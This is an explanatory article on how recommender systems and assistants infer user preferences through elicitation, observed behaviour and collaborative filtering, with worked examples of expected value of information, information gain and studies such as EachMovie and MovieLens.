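# Inferring a person's preferences from direct questions, observed behaviour and other users' data

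## What are the three ways to learn what a person prefers?

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from evidence about that person. Recommender systems, which choose the films, products or articles to show each user, depend on it, as do decision-support tools and AI assistants. A system can ask the person direct questions (elicitation), record what the person does anyway, such as clicks, purchases or edits (passive observation), or reason from people whose known preferences are similar (collaborative filtering).

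Suppose Joe joins a film service that works roughly as Netflix publicly describes its own system. The service asks him to choose a few titles he likes, and he picks three dramas. This is elicitation, and it provides a little direct information. Netflix starts members who skip this step with a diverse set of popular titles. Over the next month, Joe abandons one drama after ten minutes and finishes two thrillers. Through passive observation, the service can infer that he likes thrillers without asking him. On Netflix, such viewing supersedes the initial picks, and recent viewing counts more than older viewing. Other members with tastes like Joe's have enjoyed a courtroom series he has never heard of, so collaborative filtering puts it on his home page.

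### Preferences as numbers

A preference is a comparison between options. Viappiani's overview of the field uses the standard notation x ≽ y to mean that x is at least as good as y for the person. If x ≽ y but not y ≽ x, the person strictly prefers x. If both hold, the person is indifferent. If neither holds, the options are incomparable, perhaps because the person doesn't know enough to compare them. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. It can't represent incomparable options, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

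A ranking is enough to pick the best item from a list when all the items are free, but not when their prices differ. If Joe ranks one film above another and it costs four pounds more to rent, the ranking doesn't show whether the difference is worth four pounds to him.

A ranking is also not enough when choices involve risk. Say Joe prefers a great film to a decent one and a decent one to a bad one, and he must choose between a film that is certain to be decent and an unknown film with even chances of being great or bad. With utilities of 10, 6 and 0, the unknown film is worth 5 on average, so he should take the decent one. With utilities of 10, 4 and 0, he should gamble, even though the ranking is the same. Each recommendation of a film Joe has not seen is a gamble of this kind, because how much he will like it cannot be predicted with certainty. *Survey of Preference Elicitation Methods*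 (Chen and Pu, 2004) uses "value function" for choices with certain outcomes and "utility function" only for risky ones, where the numbers must also reflect the person's attitude to risk. Work on recommendation commonly uses "utility" for both.

Getting such numbers from a person by questions alone is slow. Chen and Pu describe the classic interview with someone who is choosing an apartment by its walking distance from work (0 to 60 minutes) and its size (10 to 30 square metres). The analyst asks for the midpoint, which is the walking time at which the person would give up as much floor space to shorten the walk from 60 minutes to that time as to shorten it from that time to zero. The person answers 40 minutes. On a scale where a 60-minute walk scores 0 and no walk scores 1, a 40-minute walk scores 0.5. The analyst then asks the same question about each half of the range, and the person answers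 15 minutes, which scores 0.75, and 48 minutes, which scores 0.25. The analyst then repeats the exercise for size.

One more question determines how much distance and size count relative to each other. The person says they would be equally happy with the smallest apartment at 20 minutes and the largest at 60. A straight line between the nearest known points gives a 20-minute walk a score of 0.7, so 0.7 times the weight on distance must equal the weight on size. Since the weights sum to 1, they are about 0.59 for distance and 0.41 for size (Chen and Pu report 0.61 and 0.39). The imaginary respondent feels "awfully woozy" about comparing the two apartments, and real respondents presumably do too.

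Chen and Pu calculate that the procedure takes at least 5n − 1 questions for n attributes, which is 9 for the apartment and 49 for a product with ten attributes. Even that figure assumes an additive utility function, which is the sum of a separate score for each attribute.

### Two forms of collaborative filtering

Collaborative filtering replaces most of this interview with data from other people. The simplest form finds similar users. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) describes a filter for Usenet, a worldwide system of online discussion groups, in which readers scored articles from 1 to 5. For each pair of readers, the program computed a correlation between −1 and +1 from the articles both had rated. In the paper's example, Ken has a correlation of +1 with Meg, 0 with Nan, and a negative correlation with Lee. To predict Ken's score for an article he has not read, the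 program averages the other readers' ratings, weighted by their correlations with him. Ken's predicted score rises both because Meg liked the article and because Lee, with whom he tends to disagree, did not. The program predicts a lower score for Nan, 3.75, because she has partly agreed with Lee in the past.

The method also works when people use the scale differently. If one reader gives only scores from 3 to 5, another gives only scores from 1 to 3, and their scores are perfectly correlated, the method predicts a 3 from the second reader when the first gives a 5.

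The other basic form uses latent factors, which are unobserved traits or user types, estimated from data, that explain why preferences occur together. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes models in which each film has a vector (a list of numbers) that records how much of each factor it has, and each user has a matching vector that records how much the user likes each factor. To predict a rating, the program multiplies the two vectors factor by factor and adds up the results.

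Much of a rating has nothing to do with this match, so the program first sets a baseline. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than average, and a critical user, also called Joe, tends to give 0.3 less. The baseline is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. Now add two factors, with invented numbers: drama as opposed to comedy, and amount of action. Let *Titanic* have the vector (0.8, 0.4), and let Joe, who loves drama and mildly dislikes action, have (1.0, −0.5). The match between them is

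(1.0 × 0.8) + (−0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6,

and the predicted rating is 3.9 + 0.6 = 4.5 stars.

The program learns the factors without anyone labelling them by hand. It adjusts all the vectors until its predictions come close to the known ratings, with a penalty on large values to avoid fitting noise. Koren and colleagues give a range of 20 to 100 factors. Some correspond to obvious things, such as the amount of action, and others have no interpretation.

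### Updating on one rating

A single predicted rating doesn't show how sure the system should be. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin, 2012) uses probabilistic models instead. In the simplest model, the latent factor is the user's type, and each new rating updates the probabilities of the types.

Suppose that 30% of members are a type that likes slow dramas and 70% are a type that likes action. The system uses these figures as its prior, the probabilities it assigns to Joe's type before it has any evidence about him. It also needs a response model, an assumption about how likely a person with given preferences is to give a certain answer or act in a certain way. Here the system assumes that 80% of drama lovers and 20% of action lovers would rate a certain courtroom film highly. When Joe rates it highly, the system multiplies each type's prior by the probability of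 that response, which gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the drama type and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the action type. The probability that Joe is a drama lover is now 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. This is the posterior, the probability after the evidence, and it becomes the prior for whatever Joe does next.

The update also changes predictions about films Joe has never seen. If 90% of drama lovers and 30% of action lovers enjoy one of these films, Joe's chance of enjoying it rises from 48% to 68%.

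The same calculation works for behaviour. If Joe never rated the courtroom film but watched it to the end, which 60% of drama lovers and 40% of action lovers would do, the probability that he is a drama lover rises only from 30% to 39%, because people finish films for many reasons. The strength of any piece of evidence therefore depends on the response model, which the system's designers must either assume or estimate from data.

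### What each source costs and covers

The three sources overlap. Collaborative filtering uses other users' data, which often consists of answers to direct questions, such as star ratings, but can also consist of observed behaviour, such as viewing records. The sources still differ in what they require of the user and in the assumptions they depend on.

| | Cost to the user | Amount of data | Reach to unseen items | Main assumption |
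|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Time and thought for every question | Small, but each answer bears directly on a preference | Any item with known attributes, if the questions were about attributes | The person can answer, and the answer matches what they want |
| Passive observation | Almost none | Large, and it grows with use | Only through a link to items the person has already used | Actions reflect preferences |
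| Collaborative filtering | None beyond the ratings or actions already on record | Very large in total, often thin for any one person | Any item that enough other people have rated or used | People who agreed before will agree again |

A service can have very few ratings from any one person. The EachMovie database, which Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin used, held ratings of 1,649 films by 74,424 people. When they kept only users with at least 75 ratings and films with at least 126 raters, 5,831 people remained, about 8% of the total. Records of behaviour fill the gaps much faster, since a service can collect them whether or not people are willing to rate. But Koren and colleagues point out that such records support only a crude judgement, such as "probably likes the product", and they give more weight to repeated actions because a single one may have nothing to do with taste.

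The assumption behind collaborative filtering had weak support at first. Resnick and colleagues cite a study of five people that found very small correlations between their preferences for newswire articles. They replied that a larger sample might contain better-matched pairs. They also suspected that two people might agree about technical articles but not about jokes, so their program kept separate ratings for each newsgroup.

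Collaborative filtering is weakest when the system has little or no data about a new user, a problem called cold start. New items have a similar problem. GroupLens, for example, could not make a prediction for an article that nobody had rated. An item's attributes help here, because a film has a genre and a director before anyone has watched it. New users may notice a delay. All four people in a GroupLens pilot test reported a start-up period before the predictions became very useful, though Resnick and colleagues could not yet say how long it would normally last.

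*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) makes the more general point that methods relying on behaviour, including collaborative filtering, often need considerable data before they support strong conclusions about a user. The paper doesn't specify how much data, and the remark comes from the introduction to a paper about asking questions, so it is better read as an informed observation than as a finding. It fits the arithmetic above, where one finished film moved the probability by nine points and one rating moved it by 33.

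Their paper also gives reason to think asking is more practical than the 49-question interview suggests. Users may lack the ability or patience to specify a whole utility function, but a system rarely needs all of it. It needs only enough to find a good option among those available, so it doesn't have to learn preferences about options that are unavailable or clearly worse than others. It can therefore limit itself to questions with a high expected value of information, meaning those whose answers should improve its best decision enough to justify the user's time and effort.

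In practice, most major streaming platforms now combine collaborative filtering with information about the titles and signals from behaviour, according to the news site Quartz.

### From interviews to assistants

Elicitation is the oldest of the three as a formal method. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the interview described above in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, a standard work on decision analysis, which helps people reason through hard choices. Viappiani notes that such classic methods were designed for high-risk decisions and very precise measurement. Their questions, he writes, are often hard to answer and more exact than the decision requires.

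The term "collaborative filtering" comes from Tapestry, an early system for filtering electronic documents. Tapestry users had to decide whose evaluations to follow, but GroupLens automatically calculated how much weight to give each person's ratings, so readers did not need to know whose opinions they were relying on. Film and music recommenders later used collaborative filtering, followed by online shops such as Amazon. The Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, made latent factor models popular.

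Researchers in artificial intelligence automated the decision analyst's interview. The program starts with an estimate of the user's utility function, asks a question, updates the estimate based on the answer, and repeats this until it is ready to make a recommendation. Viappiani's overview lists personal assistants among the applications. An assistant built on a language model can use all three sources within one conversation. It can ask what tone an email should have and take into account how the user rewrites the first line. Its training also draws on other people's preferences, often through a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs.

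## How does active collaborative filtering choose its next question?

Ordinary collaborative filtering uses whatever ratings a user happens to have given, while active collaborative filtering also chooses which ratings to ask for. This matters most for new users, who may answer only a few questions before they lose patience. Rashid, Albert and colleagues point out in *Getting to Know You* (2002) that a food service learns little by asking whether someone likes vanilla ice cream, because most people do, and that a travel service learns little by asking about Burkina Faso, because most people haven't been there.

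In *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2003), Boutilier and colleagues proposed a general rule that the system should ask the question with the highest expected value of information (EVOI). A question's EVOI is how much its answer is expected to improve the system's best recommendation.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the system has to recommend one film. Boutilier and colleagues use the rating a user would give a film as its utility, which leaves out things like the price of the rental. The best recommendation is then the film with the highest expected rating, and the value of recommending it right away is

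V(now) = max over films j of [ Σ over ratings r of r × P(j gets r) ].

Here P(j gets r) is the probability that the user would give film j the rating r, given the ratings the system already has. The sum is the film's expected rating, and "max" is the highest expected rating among the films the user hasn't rated.

Now suppose the system asks the user to rate film q. For each possible answer a, it updates its probabilities and finds the best film again. If V(after a) is that film's expected rating, then

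EVOI(q) = [ Σ over answers a of P(q gets a) × V(after a) ] − V(now).

P(q gets a) is the probability the system assigns to the answer before it asks. The bracket is therefore the expected rating of the film it will recommend after receiving the answer, and subtracting V(now) gives the expected improvement from asking.

In a small example, Joe is either type A or type B, and the service can recommend only film X or film Y. It can ask him about film Q or film Z.

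| | Type A (60% likely) | Type B (40% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of film X | 5 | 2 |
| Rating of film Y | 2 | 5 |
| Share who like film Q | 90% | 20% |
| Share who like film Z | 50% | 50% |

If the service asks no question, it recommends X, because X has an expected rating of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 and Y has 3.2.

If the service asks Joe about Q, there is a 62% chance that he will say he likes it (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2). In that case he is 87% likely to be an A, and the service recommends X, with an expected rating of 4.61. If he dislikes Q, he is 84% likely to be a B, and the service switches to Y, with an expected rating of 4.53. The average is 0.62 × 4.61 + 0.38 × 4.53 = 4.58, so the EVOI is 4.58 − 3.8 = 0.78. Knowing Joe's type for certain would raise the expected rating to 5, an improvement of 1.2, so this question achieves, on average, about two thirds of the possible improvement.

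All of the gain comes from the switch to Y. If the service recommended X whatever Joe said, his answer would change its confidence in X but would not improve the recommendation.

The formula can also give a question a negative value, because the system no longer counts a film among those it can recommend once Joe has rated it. If it asks him about X, his answer reveals his type, but only Y is left to recommend. Y has an expected rating of 3.2, so the EVOI is 3.2 − 3.8 = −0.6. Excluding rated films makes sense if people rate only films they have already seen, but it makes less sense if the service plays Joe a clip and asks for his reaction, which Boutilier and colleagues also suggest, because he could still enjoy the whole film.

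### When to stop asking

Questions also have drawbacks, such as delay and mental effort. The system should keep asking only while the benefit of the best available question outweighs its drawbacks.

Suppose a travel assistant must choose between a £200 flight with a stopover and a £260 direct flight. It thinks avoiding the stopover is worth either £40 or £100 to the traveller, with equal probability. The direct flight would therefore leave the traveller either £20 worse off or £40 better off than the cheaper one, an average gain of £10, so the assistant should book it if it doesn't ask. If it asks first, it will book the direct flight only when that gains £40, which happens half the time, so the average gain is £20. The question is therefore worth £10. The assistant should ask if the traveller can answer in a few seconds, but probably not if the answer takes half an hour of checking train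 times.

If the direct flight cost only £230, it would be the better choice in both cases, so the question would be worth nothing even though the assistant would know just as little about the traveller.

For films, EVOI is measured in rating points, so the user's effort in answering a question has to be measured in rating points too. Boutilier and colleagues suggest that the system stop asking when EVOI falls below a threshold, but they don't set one. For many users in their data, even the best question had negligible EVOI, so a threshold could have saved those users some effort.

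It is simpler to ask every new user for the same number of ratings. For years MovieLens, a film site run by the GroupLens research group, required 15 ratings before it gave personalised recommendations, according to GroupLens' *Recommending for new users is surprisingly difficult*, which questions why the number shouldn't be ten or five. A fixed quota requires as many ratings from a user whose tastes are clear after four as from one whose tastes are still unclear after 14.

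### Entropy and information gain

An obvious alternative to EVOI is to ask about whatever the system is most unsure of. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a set of possible outcomes with probabilities p is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p.

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

In the example, Joe is equally likely to like or dislike Z, so his answer has an entropy of 1 bit. He has a 62% chance of liking Q, which gives an entropy of 0.96 bits. A rule that picks the film with the highest entropy would choose Z, even though asking about Z has an EVOI of 0. Half of each type likes Z, so whatever Joe answers, he is still 60% likely to be an A, and the service still recommends X.

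Information gain is a better measure than the entropy of the answer. It is the expected fall in the entropy of the system's beliefs about the user. Asking about Z has an information gain of 0. Asking about Q should reduce the entropy of Joe's type from 0.97 bits to 0.58, a gain of 0.39 bits.

Even so, information gain and EVOI can pick different questions. Suppose half of the members like musicals, whatever their type, and the service has no musicals to offer. Asking Joe whether he likes musicals gains one bit, more than twice as much as asking about Q, but it can't change the recommendation. Information gain would choose the musicals question, while EVOI would choose Q. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, note more generally that often only a small part of the information about a user is relevant to the decision.

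They also note that information gain is often easier to compute. Information gain can also favor questions whose answers only become useful later, an advantage the example doesn't show. If the service adds musicals next month, Joe's answer will become useful, but an EVOI calculation limited to today's recommendation doesn't include that future value.

### Types of film and attitudes to them

With two types of user, Joe has to be an A or a B about everything, but real people's tastes are more mixed. Boutilier and colleagues used a model called multiple-cause vector quantization, developed by David Ross and Richard Zemel, which sorts films into types and gives each user a separate attitude to each type. Their version had 12 types of film and four possible attitudes to each, so its 48 attitudes can describe 4¹², or about 17 million, combinations of tastes.

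The program finds the types from the ratings, and they need not be genres. One type included both *The Godfather* and *Mary Poppins*. For one test user, the most probable attitude to this type predicted ratings of 5.8 out of 6 for *The Godfather* and 2.4 for *Mary Poppins*; the actual ratings were 6 and 1. For another user, the most probable attitude predicted 5.3 for *Mary Poppins* and 3.2 for *Pulp Fiction*; the actual ratings were 5 and 2. The films seem to belong together because a person's opinion of some helps predict their opinion of the others.

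The model predicts a rating as follows:

P(j gets r) = Σ over types k of P(film j is type k) × [ Σ over attitudes l of P(user has attitude l to type k) × P(r, given k and l) ].

The last term is the probability that someone with that attitude would give film j the rating r if the film is of that type. Suppose a film is 75% likely to be of one type and 25% likely to be of another. If Joe's probable attitudes imply an average rating of 5 in the first case and 3 in the second, his expected rating is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.5.

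The program learns the film types and the rating probabilities in advance. While Joe uses the service, the program updates only the probabilities of his attitudes. His rating of a film therefore affects predictions about other films only by changing those probabilities.

### Making the calculation fast enough

To calculate the exact value of a question, the program has to update its prediction for every other film after each possible answer, and it has to repeat this for every question it could ask. With 1,003 films and six possible ratings, that is about six million updated predictions (6 × 1,003 × 1,003) before each question, while the user waits. Boutilier and colleagues found two ways to do most of this computation in advance.

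One way to save work is to rule out films that can't become the best recommendation. Before any user arrives, the program calculates the most that each answer about film q could change the expected rating of film j for any user, by searching for the user attitudes that would make the change largest. Suppose the current favourite has an expected rating of 5.0 and the answer could lower it by at most 0.3, while another film has 4.2 and could rise by at most 0.4. The favourite would still lead by 4.7 to 4.6, so the program can skip the other film. The actual test averages the limits over the possible answers. In the experiment, this eliminated a large share of the films at the start of an interaction and a fairly substantial share later on.

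The other is to ask only prototype questions. If ratings of two films would change the program's probabilities in nearly the same way, it needs to consider asking about only one of them. The program describes each film by a list of numbers, which combine the probability of each type with the probability of each rating under each attitude. The distance between two films is the sum of the absolute differences between their lists. If that distance is at most ε, asking about one film instead of the other changes the expected rating of any third film by at most 12ε. Expected ratings on a scale from 1 to 6 can't change by more than 5 points, so this bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.4. Boutilier and colleagues expected that much tighter bounds were possible.

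To choose the prototypes, the program went through the films in order from most ratings to fewest and kept each one that was far enough from all the films it had already kept. Starting with the films that have the most ratings favours questions that people can answer. A moderate setting kept 406 films and a stricter one kept 215. With 215 questions, the number of predictions falls from six million to about 1.3 million, before the limits reduce it further.

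### The EachMovie experiment

Boutilier and colleagues tested all this on the reduced EachMovie data described earlier, which covered 1,003 films. They trained the model on 4,831 of the 5,831 users, tested it on the other 1,000, and repeated this with five random splits.

The program received a few randomly chosen ratings from each test user, and the rest stayed hidden. It asked about one hidden film, received the user's real rating, and then recommended the remaining hidden film with the highest expected rating. Recommendations were judged by model loss, the difference between the user's rating of their favourite hidden film and their rating of the recommended one. If Joe rated his favourite hidden film 6 and the recommended film 4, the loss was 2. The experiment measured how much a single question reduced the loss.

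Questions chosen by EVOI reduced it significantly more than random questions did, especially when the program started with few ratings. Asking about the films whose existing ratings had the highest entropy gave virtually the same results as asking at random, which is to be expected if many of those films were like Z.

EVOI also did best with a simpler model that assigned each user to one of 40 types, though its advantage was smaller. The simpler model made better recommendations after only one or two ratings, and the model with film types and attitudes did better after that. Limiting the questions to 406 films gave results reasonably close to the full set's. With 215 films, the improvement was smaller but still significantly greater than with random questions. The paper shows these gains only in graphs, so it is better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for the size of the gains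 in rating points.

The researchers acknowledged several limits of the test. The program could ask only about films the user had rated, because the data contained no other answers. A real service would often pick films the user has never seen. The test also didn't build each question on the answer to the previous one. When the program went from three known ratings to four, the fourth was a rating selected in advance, not the answer to its last question. The results therefore show the value of one well-chosen question when different numbers of ratings are already known, not the effect of asking five in a row. The pool of usable test users also shrank considerably as the number of known ratings increased.

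Another limit is that the rule is myopic, meaning it values each question as if it were the last. Suppose the service can offer Joe a film he is certain to rate 4, or a Korean horror film that he would rate 5 if he likes both horror and subtitled films, and 1 otherwise. There is a 50% chance that he likes horror and, independently, a 50% chance that he likes subtitles, so the Korean film has an expected rating of 2. If Joe says he likes horror, that rises to 3, which is still below 4, so the question has an EVOI of 0. The same is true of the question about subtitles. But if the service asks both, there is a 25% chance that he says yes to each and gets a film he rates 5 instead of 4. The two questions together are worth 0.25, yet a myopic rule gives no reason to ask either. Information gain would favour both, since each resolves a full bit.

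A system that looked several questions ahead would find the pair. Boutilier and colleagues left this to later work because it takes much more computation.

### Questions that people can answer

The EVOI formula does not account for the possibility that a user hasn't seen the film they are asked to rate. Boutilier and colleagues planned to add a term for this, and the work of Rashid and colleagues on MovieLens shows how badly a system can perform without one. At the time, the site showed new members pages of ten films until they had rated at least ten.

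In a pilot, Rashid and colleagues showed users the films with the highest-entropy ratings first. Two users each had to look through several hundred films to find ten they could rate, because a film that hardly anyone has seen can still have high entropy, for example if its only two ratings are a 1 and a 5.

They multiplied a film's entropy by its popularity, which they used as an estimate of the chance that the user can rate it. The result estimates how many bits the system will learn from showing the film. EVOI can be adjusted in the same way. If 20% of members have seen Q, showing it to Joe is worth 0.2 × 0.78, or about 0.16. A film with an EVOI of 0.3 that 80% of members have seen is worth 0.24, so it is the better choice. This assumes that the system learns nothing about Joe's taste from finding out that he hasn't seen a film, which is only roughly true.

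Rashid and colleagues first compared several strategies in a simulation with 7,335 MovieLens users who had each rated at least 200 films. For a given number of films shown, popularity times entropy gave the most accurate predictions, with popularity alone close behind. Entropy alone did very badly.

A personalised strategy showed each user films that often go together with the ones they had already rated. It found far more films that people could rate than any other strategy did, but surprisingly, the predictions hardly improved. With 57 ratings per user, they were about as accurate as those from a random strategy with eight. The researchers suspected that once someone had rated one *Star Trek* film, the strategy kept offering more of them, so the system gathered more ratings about a taste it had already identified. EVOI should be less prone to this, because a fifth *Star Trek* rating would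 rarely change the recommendation.

They then tried some of the strategies on 351 people who joined MovieLens over ten days. In the simulation, multiplying popularity (the number of ratings) by entropy had given a score that depended almost entirely on popularity, so they used the logarithm of the number of ratings instead to give entropy more influence.

| Strategy | New members | Gave up | Average pages viewed by those who finished |
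|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular first | 91 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Personalised | 92 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Log popularity × entropy | 92 | 13 | 4.0 |
| The site's existing, mostly random method | 76 | 16 | 7.0 |

People who declined to try an experimental method got the existing one, so the last row can't be compared fairly with the others. The live test also measured only effort. Together, the live test and the simulation suggest that it's hard to do better than showing a new user popular films. However, Rashid and colleagues warned that a service that always does this might end up recommending only generally popular films, and they advised showing new users a few random ones as well.

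### Overconfidence after a few ratings

EVOI depends on probability estimates that can be badly wrong when the system has seen only a few ratings. Jin and Si (2004), in *A Bayesian Approach toward Active Learning for Collaborative Filtering*, argue that earlier methods, including EVOI, relied too heavily on a single estimated model of the user.

In one model, each user is a mixture of types, such as 60% A and 40% B, and the system has to estimate the proportions. The standard approach is maximum likelihood, which picks the mixture that would make the observed ratings most probable. Suppose Joe has rated one film, and 80% of type A users but only 20% of type B users would have given it that rating. The mixture that makes his rating most probable is 100% A, so after one rating the system treats Joe as purely type A and chooses its next question on that basis.

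Jin and Si correct this by considering every possible mixture and weighting each one by how well it explains the rating. If all mixtures were equally probable at first, Joe's expected share of A after this one rating is 60%, not 100%. They then average the expected benefit of each question over all the mixtures, using these weights. An exact average would take too long to compute, so they approximate the probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions that gives the average as a formula. For Joe, the approximation gives an A share of 67%, compared with the exact 60%.

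Their method chooses the question that should bring the estimated mixture closest to the true one, instead of the question that maximises EVOI. It is therefore designed to model the user accurately, not to improve the recommendation.

To test their method, Jin and Si gave the system three ratings from each test user, let it ask for five more, and measured the average error of its predictions for 20 other films. Their method had the lowest error on both datasets they used, EachMovie and another set of film ratings. Two entropy-based methods that relied on the single estimated model did consistently worse than random questions. One chose questions to reduce uncertainty about the user's type, and on EachMovie it barely reduced the error. Jin and Si explain that most users are mixtures of types, so trying to narrow them down to one is a mistake. The other method chose questions to reduce uncertainty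 about the user's ratings and lowered the error from 1.15 to 1.03 points.

This is good evidence that overconfidence can ruin the choice of questions, but weaker evidence against EVOI, which Jin and Si didn't test. The model that Boutilier and colleagues used is also less likely to become certain after a single answer, because it starts each new user with attitude probabilities learned from the whole population and updates them with each rating.

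### Catalogues with a million items

The shortcuts from 2003 were designed for a catalogue of about a thousand films. Vendrov and colleagues wanted to use EVOI with catalogues of up to a million items. Their system asks users which of two items they would prefer, and a million items make about 500 billion pairs. Even with 1,682 films, checking every pair took more than a day.

The system represents each user and each item as a vector, as in the latent factor models described earlier, and an item's utility to a user is how well their vectors match. It represents its uncertainty about Joe as a sample of several hundred vectors that he might have. Its response model assumes that he usually picks the item with the higher utility, but makes more mistakes when the two utilities are close.

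Searching a catalogue is slow because items are separate points, so a program can't gradually turn one film into a slightly better one. Vendrov and colleagues instead let the question contain imaginary items, whose vectors can take any values. EVOI changes smoothly with these values, so the program can repeatedly adjust them to increase EVOI. This method, gradient ascent, runs on the same software that trains neural networks.

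The program then has to replace the imaginary items with real ones. It works out which real item it would recommend after each possible answer, and asks Joe to compare those items. Picking the real items nearest to the imaginary ones can ruin the question, because they may differ only in ways that reveal nothing useful.

A theorem that Viappiani and Boutilier published in 2010 justifies this step. If people always choose the option they prefer, replacing the options in a question with the items the system would recommend after each answer never lowers the EVOI. The longer version of the paper, *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019), sketches the proof. A person who chooses directly between the two recommendations always gets the one that is better for them, and no other question can match people to those two items more accurately. In the two-type example,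 the service would recommend X to an A and Y to a B, so it should ask Joe to choose between X and Y. This raises the expected rating from 3.8 to 5. If people sometimes choose wrongly, the replacement can reduce the EVOI, but only by a limited amount.

The table gives the average time, in seconds, each method took to produce one question. The greedy method builds a question by repeatedly adding the item that helps most. The two gradient methods differ in how often they check the imaginary items against the real catalogue.

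| | 1,682 films, choice of two | 200,000 books, choice of two | 1 million books, choice of two | 1 million books, choice of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.01 | 0.14 | 4.26 | 17.62 |
| Gradient, with regular checks | 2.56 | 2.24 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Gradient, with one check at the end | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The gradient methods are slower for small catalogues, but their running time hardly grows with the number of items. They are the better choice only for very large catalogues or for questions with many options.

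The gradient method's questions were about as good as those of other good methods. Vendrov and colleagues measured regret, the utility a user loses when the system recommends something other than their best item. With artificial data, the gradient method with regular checks reduced average regret from 10.45 to 1.0 in five questions, while three faster rules of thumb needed seven. With MovieLens films, the gradient and greedy methods both took six questions to eliminate about 90% of the regret. A
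very simple rule, which picks two possible users at random from the sample and asks Joe to choose between their favourite films, took five. With 200,000 books, the gradient method did well only when it used this rule to choose its starting point, and even then its first question had an EVOI of about 0.076, against 0.089 for the other methods.

The film experiment also showed a drawback of myopic selection. Checking every pair finds the question with the highest EVOI, and it reduced regret the most over the first two questions, but it then lost its lead and needed six questions, like the faster methods. Another method, which searched only among the five items with the highest expected utility, had the best first question but needed nine. Vendrov and colleagues conclude that systems should plan several questions ahead, though their own method doesn't.

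All users in these experiments were simulated. The program drew a user vector at random and generated answers from the same kind of response model that the system assumed, so the results show how well the search works when the system's assumptions about people are true. Real users may be unable to answer some questions, for instance if they have to compare two films they haven't seen.

For that reason, Vendrov and colleagues also tried questions about attributes, such as whether the user prefers comedy or drama, assuming that the two options are otherwise equal. They described each film by 100 tags that the program could ask about. When each option had a single tag, the gradient method came close to finding the best possible question, at least when there were few options. When each option combined several tags and there were many options, a greedy method did better. In an example from the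 longer version, the program asks about tags such as "predictable". This tag separates users well, but people who enjoy predictable films probably wouldn't describe their taste that way.

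## What do the simple utility models leave out?

To calculate EVOI, Boutilier and colleagues assumed "for simplicity" that the system recommends a single film whose utility is its rating, so the best choice is the film with the highest mean rating. They noted that the formulas could be adapted to other decision rules. Many systems also assume that utility is additive. Each of these assumptions causes problems in some cases but not others.

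### Recommending a list

According to *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, recommender systems usually define value as the utility of the top recommended item, although many show the user a list.

In the two-type example, Joe is 60% likely to be an A, who rates film X 5 and film Y 2, and 40% likely to be a B, who does the reverse. Suppose there is also a film X2, which everyone rates the same as X. The mean ratings are 3.8 for X, 3.8 for X2 and 3.2 for Y, so a service that recommends the two films with the highest means will show X and X2. If Joe watches the better of the two films, his expected rating from this list is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8, the same as from X alone. His expected rating from a list of X and Y is 5, because each type rates one of them 5.

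The repair is to value the list as a whole:

V(list) = Σ over types t of P(t) × [ highest rating that type t gives to any film in the list ].

Variety adds more value when the service is less certain of the user's type. If p is the probability that Joe is an A, replacing X2 with Y adds 3 × (1 − p) to the value of the list. The gain is 1.2 points at the start and about 0.4 after Joe says he likes film Q, which raises p to 0.87. If the service were certain of his type, a duplicate would not lower the list's value.

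A varied list can also make a question unnecessary. Asking Joe about Q was worth 0.78 points when the service could recommend only one film. If it can show X and Y side by side, the list is already worth 5 points, so asking adds nothing. A system that calculates EVOI for one film and then shows several may therefore ask too many questions.

All this assumes that Joe can tell which film he'd prefer before he watches it. If he picks at random, X and Y are worth 3.5 on average, and the two similar films, at 3.8, are the better list.

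Finding the best list is also harder than finding the best film. A catalogue of 1,003 films contains about 500,000 pairs and about 3 × 10²³ lists of ten. Instead of checking every list, a program can build one greedily, adding one film at a time. In this example it picks X and then Y, but greedy selection can miss the best list. Suppose the catalogue also has a film that both types rate 4. The program picks that film first, because it has the highest mean, and then adds X. The resulting list is worth 4.6, while X and Y together are worth 5.

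### Errors in ratings

The next assumption is that a rating equals the film's utility. Even if Joe's opinion of a film never changes, he may not give it the same rating twice. Suppose he thinks of a film as a 4, but rates it 4 only half the time and otherwise gives it a 3 or a 5 with equal probability. The best possible prediction is 4, and its average squared error is 0.5. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, a study of users of a commercial film recommendation site, uses the term "magic barrier" for this minimum expected error, which no algorithm can beat. Once a system's error is close to the barrier, further questions can't make it predict ratings much better.

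Errors of this size are harmless when Joe likes one film much more than another. If his ratings are never off by more than one point, he will still rate a film he considers a 5 above one he considers a 2. The errors matter more when the system has to choose between a 4 and a 4.2, or when it has only two or three ratings.

Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) studied this noise in user ratings in *I Like It... I Like It Not*. One remedy is to ask people to rate the same items again. In the example, averaging two independent ratings would halve the squared error, from 0.5 to 0.25. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) tested this remedy in a companion paper and reported very significant gains in accuracy. Since re-rating everything is impractical, they also measured the gains from re-rating only some items. An active system would have to choose between repeating a question and asking about a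 new film.

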